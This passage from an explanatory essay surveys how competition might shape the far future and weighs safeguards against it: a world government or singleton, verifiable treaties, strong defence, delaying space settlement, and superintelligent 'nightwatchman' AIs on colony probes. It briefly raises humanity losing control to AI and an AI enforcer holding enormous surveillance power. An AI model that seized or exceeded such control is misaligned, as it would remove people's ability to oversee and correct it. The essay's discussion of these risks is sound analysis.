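The safeguards might also fail together, because the mistrust that prevented a world government could prevent agreements too. If that raised *a* to 80%, the result would be 20%.

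The formula gives a lower bound only if competition is certain to decide the future once all three safeguards are missing. If it did so only 60% of the time, the 12.5% would fall to 7.5%. But competition might also decide the future when a safeguard exists, since a world government could be incompetent or collapse. If that happened in 10% of the remaining cases, it would add 8.75 percentage points, raising the 7.5% to about 16%. Assadi also adjusts for the chance that people die out or lose control to AI first. If that chance were 20%, the original 12.5% would become 10%.

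A safeguard also has to last. Assadi points out that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time Earth can still support life. If a government had a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each century, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million. Advanced AI might improve those odds, because people could entrust their rules to systems that don't age and restore an earlier copy if a system's goals drifted.

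One safeguard could also last until another took over. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies too far apart for anyone in one group to attack another.

### Why Bostrom wants a single highest authority

Bostrom argues that if competition is leading towards a world of unconscious outsourcers or joyless workers, only a singleton can prevent it.

The alternative of stopping such minds from ever arising would be hard, because even minds copied without errors change when they learn, gain new abilities or exchange modules with other minds, and nobody could predict all the results. Bostrom suggests that uploads could give a trusted copy the power to undo a change that turned out badly, but this would help only those who wanted to be corrected. Complete prevention might require a society that banned experiments and never changed, which Bostrom considers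 undesirable in itself. There is also no ethical way to remove the people alive today who already have the preferences that would spread.

The alternative is to change how profitable different ways of life are. Suppose one upload outsources most of its thinking and earns 12 units, while another does its own thinking and earns 10. If both spend their income on making copies, the first kind will gradually take over. A tax of 1 unit on the first, paid to the second, leaves each with 11, so neither spreads faster. A ban on outsourcing would also make them equal, but at only 10 units each, because it would remove the extra wealth that outsourcing creates.

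Bostrom considers whether people who value conscious, enjoyable lives could pay to preserve them without any tax. He gives three reasons for doubt. More productive rivals might rob them or gain control of the law. Their own values might change. Even if they all wanted such lives to survive, each would be tempted to let others pay. Suppose each unit spent on preservation is worth 0.00001 units to each of a million people. Together they gain 10 units, but the person who pays gets back only 0.00001.

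A single country could tax and subsidise its own citizens, but it would still have to compete with other countries. If the country in the example grows by 11% a year while an equally large neighbour full of untaxed outsourcers grows by 12%, the neighbour will be ten times as large after about 260 years. Uploads that copied themselves quickly could reach that point much sooner. The country might also foresee this and abandon its policy long before then. Bostrom concludes that selection would reappear at the level of countries, so only an authority with no outside competitors could stop it.

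But the neighbour could not grow forever. After 260 years, it would be about six trillion times its original size. If the smaller country could defend what it held, its share would stop shrinking when the neighbour stopped growing. Strong defence could therefore protect valued ways of life without a singleton, though Bostrom would still regard everything the neighbour had claimed as a great loss.

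Bostrom's "singleton" could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers or a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. The last two are close to Assadi's strong agreements. A singleton could also leave most of life alone and intervene only when some development threatened its basic rules, so the proposal is less extreme than the word may suggest.

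### Tyranny, stagnation and mistakes

The world might not get one of the better versions of world government. Assadi suggests that one might grow out of international bodies, which can offer or withhold benefits but generally can't use force. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency withholds help with nuclear power from countries it believes are secretly building weapons. A world government might also arise through conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi imagines a similar acceleration taking some country from 15% to 95%. That country might then set the rules without consulting anyone.

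A bad world government could be very hard to remove. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state would have no foreign rivals to show its subjects, or even its rulers, that a better life was possible. Such a state could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might help it survive, because rulers who forbid all change don't have to work out which changes are dangerous.

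In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson worries that even a well-meaning world government would decay. Large computer programs become so tangled that engineers eventually replace them, legal systems grow more complicated, and older firms grow more slowly. Innovation also seems to do better where many organisations compete. These comparisons are only suggestive, and Hanson leaves open whether a simple enough system could avoid decay. Hanson also grants that global governance can prevent wars, widen trade and deal with problems such as climate change.

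Carlsmith describes a choice between too much control and too little. To keep locusts from taking over, an authority might restrict reproduction, new technology, military power and settlement. Carlsmith compares this to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. People who support such control tend to imagine the version they would like best, but they may get a much worse one.

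The control might not work, either, because selection also happens inside a government, where officials who value power for its own sake may rise fastest. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on locust-like values. A questioner at the talk proposed a narrower rule, allowing all values except those. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a few kinds of value were dangerously competitive, but said somebody would have to check the others first.

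Whether a world government is worth the risk depends partly on how bad competition would be. If there is a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future, as in the illustrative estimate, and half of those futures would be catastrophes, a world government that reliably prevented them would remove a 6.25% risk. But if it brought a greater risk of permanent tyranny, and the tyranny would be just as bad, the world would be better off without it. Nobody knows the actual numbers, but the example shows that a real danger from competition isn't enough to justify a world government.

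A government that worked well on Earth might also want to keep everyone there. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a future world government would manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values, and would then notice that a single colony that escaped control and kept expanding could undo all of this. Distant colonists couldn't wait for the central government to approve each decision, or take part in its debates without slowing them enormously. Hanson therefore thinks the authorities may be tempted to ban interstellar settlement. A commenter objected that people escape even from North Korea, so a ban that never failed would require extraordinary tyranny.

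### What makes an agreement hold

Assadi suggests that promoting agreements between separate powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. The fishers of Alanya kept an agreement without outside enforcement, and countries have sometimes done so on a much larger scale.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They later agreed to phase out CFCs, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty. It restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Industry could make substitutes, so a country that gave up CFCs did not fall far behind its rivals. Air monitoring could also reveal cheating. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, monitoring stations detected the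 increase, researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

A race for AI or space resources would be harder to control in each of these ways. A country that held back could lose its whole position, no substitute offers the same advantage, and foreign sensors can't easily detect work inside a data centre. Inspectors would have to go inside, where they might learn secrets that helped their own side. Assadi suggests that cryptography could help. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a country might be able to prove that it was within a limit without showing how its weapons worked. But technology may improve deception as much as inspection.

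Discovering a violation is useful only if the violator then loses something. One proposal, which Assadi takes from work on climate treaties, is for each country to hand over a large deposit in advance and lose it if it cheats. Good inspection makes this much more practical because the deposit can be smaller. In the earlier example, two actors each hold 100 units, and either can gain 10 by breaking a promise to hold back. If inspectors catch every cheat, a deposit of just over 10 units is enough. If they catch only one in five, it has to be more than 50, and if they catch one in twenty, more than 200, twice what either actor owns.

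Someone also has to hold the deposits, and a very powerful country might take its own back by force. Software can already hold money under cryptographic rules that no single party controls. Assadi notes that people now use such services mostly for ransomware and other crimes, but thinks they might one day be reliable enough for treaties.

Wealth could make agreement easier in another way. Most people value an extra dollar less as they grow richer, so a rich society has less to gain from gambling on a war. However, this describes present human psychology, and minds whose desire for more never weakened would not have this reason to settle.

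### AI developers try to slow down

AI companies already face these problems. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading developers signed an open letter, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

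Anthropic, a leading AI company, suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development, loosely modelled on treaties that limited nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company said all the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa replied that he did not think the call was genuine.

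In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually other countries, including China, would join them. The commentator Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but that President Trump rejected it and China dismissed it as a Cold War tactic.

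On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. But a company that delays can lose much of its lead while hardly changing when the technology arrives, because its rivals keep working.

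Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complained that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original starting date or would see the new one. It added that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October. The post accepted that there had probably been some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outside checks are at least possible, because Anthropic has let researchers from the non-profit METR review internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

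Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the whole industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", with companies using the extra time to build serious controls. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic hopes to stay at the front and set an example of responsible practice, but that this also pushes its rivals to hurry.

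The research group AI Futures Project has published a more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China pause the most advanced research for a couple of years and check each other for cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* found the plan more optimistic about growth than its critics suggest, but compared the political cooperation it requires to a fairy tale.

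### What strong defence leaves unprotected

If defence were strong enough, groups would not need an agreement to end the race. They could compete hard until they were safe and then live by their own values, as Shulman's Eudaimonians plan to do. Assadi cautions that this works only if people are willing to give up comforts now for benefits in the distant future.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) lists three dangers that would remain even if every star system could hold off its neighbours. Settlers might still waste resources racing for unclaimed systems. One reckless system might trigger a disaster, such as vacuum decay, that destroys all the others. And a cruel civilisation could create enormous suffering behind defences that nobody could break.

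Strong defence, Assadi's third safeguard, lets a peaceful society ignore its rivals, but it also protects any society that tortures its inhabitants. It can therefore let people choose their way of life without ensuring that their choices are good or that everyone survives them.

### Leaving the reach of the law

Distance weakens the other safeguards too. In *Outrunning the law* (2015), Armstrong, Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh consider what might happen if a powerful group tried to control a weaker one in space. They assume that each group can turn new material into more industry, and that machines can do some mental work. A group that wanted freedom could then leave at a large fraction of the speed of light, or expand rapidly to claim as many resources as possible.

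Suppose fugitives leave at half the speed of light, and police follow a year later at 60% of light speed. The police catch up about three light years from home. But if the fugitives travel at 99% of light speed and the police at 99.5%, the police catch up about 197 light years from home. If both travel at the same top speed, the police can't catch up as long as the fugitives keep moving.

The authorities could instead settle every possible destination first. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that such expansion could prevent escape. This agrees with Sandberg's conclusion that a group with more resources can beat a weaker rival everywhere if it can see what the rival is doing. But a government that tried this would have to begin a vast expansion itself, perhaps before it had decided how to govern the result.

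Punishing settlers after they arrive would be even less practical, as Torres argued in the Nautilus essay. News of a conquest could take millions of years to reach another galaxy. Forethought adds that civilisations in the nearest galaxies might prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the fighting to others.

The same delay would hamper trade. Suppose someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to use some of their resources as the other wishes. If the partner in Andromeda cheats from the start, the person on Earth might keep the bargain for two million years before finding out, and could not then recover the resources already used.

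### A guard on every probe

Enforcement might not reach distant settlers fast enough. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could instead give all its colonists a basic desire to obey a few laws, including one requiring them to pass on the same desire. He adds that each generation should check its successors more carefully as technology improves.

The improvement matters because small risks add up over many generations. Suppose a line of colonies has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rules in each generation. The chance that it gets through a million generations without a violation is only about 37%. If better checks halved that risk with each generation, the total chance of a violation would stay below two in a million, however long the line lasted. Technology can't improve forever, but later colonies could keep reducing the risk by adding more independent checks.

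Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent AI "nightwatchman". The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The nightwatchman would remain stronger than anyone in the colony. It would stop people from stealing, building weapons that could destroy the universe or creating suffering on a vast scale, and it would let a new probe leave only if it carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed any rules against racing. People could otherwise govern themselves, and they could ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with distant partners, which would solve the trading problem between Earth and Andromeda.

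The proposal doesn't depend on punishment, but it concentrates enormous power. The nightwatchman might have to watch every large factory and inspect how people use their computers. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan if nobody could guarantee that these systems would enforce only a narrow set of rules, and no developer can guarantee that today.

A shared flaw would also be dangerous. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them fail. With ten independent designs, there is almost no chance that all ten are flawed, but nearly a 10% chance that at least one is. Variety is safer if a failure harms only the colonies that use the faulty design, but more dangerous if one failed colony can destroy everyone. The best choice therefore depends partly on whether anyone can cause vacuum decay.

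The rules might be wrong, so Forethought would let legitimate authorities send updates, for example when scientists discovered a new danger. If the rules are too easy to change, somebody may rewrite them for their own benefit, but if they are too hard to change, a moral mistake could last for billions of years. The systems could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies, but then nothing would be left to prevent suffering within each galaxy.

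### The case for waiting

All of these schemes would be easiest to establish before anyone left for other stars. Relatively few organisations would be able to launch probes, they would be close enough to inspect, and messages between them would take hours at most. Once settlers had spread out, each new rule would take years or millennia to reach them, and they might no longer want it, especially if the race had favoured those who rejected restraint.

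Forethought therefore suggests delaying settlement until people have had time to think about the rules, and perhaps until technology is advanced enough for them to see which dangers the rules must prevent. Bostrom likewise suggests that a singleton could postpone wide settlement until it knew how to remain stable.

Waiting wastes very little if nobody else launches in the meantime. The limit of the reachable universe is now about 15 billion light years away, and each year of delay brings it about one light year closer. A delay of 1,000 years would therefore put only about one five-millionth of the reachable volume permanently out of range. The stars would also burn some fuel, but they have billions of years' worth left.

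If countries agreed to delay large-scale expansion into space, one that launched secretly could claim most of what the others had left alone. A delay would therefore need reliable inspection of anything large enough to send out self-replicating machines. Countries could still build observatories, or settle nearby worlds under close inspection.

A delay would also leave everyone exposed to the same disasters for longer, and the authority that enforced it might find reasons never to end it. Countries could reduce the second risk by agreeing at the start on an expiry date and on who could extend it. But a government that controlled all the launch sites could ignore the date, so several independent powers would need to keep the ability to launch while agreeing not to use it.
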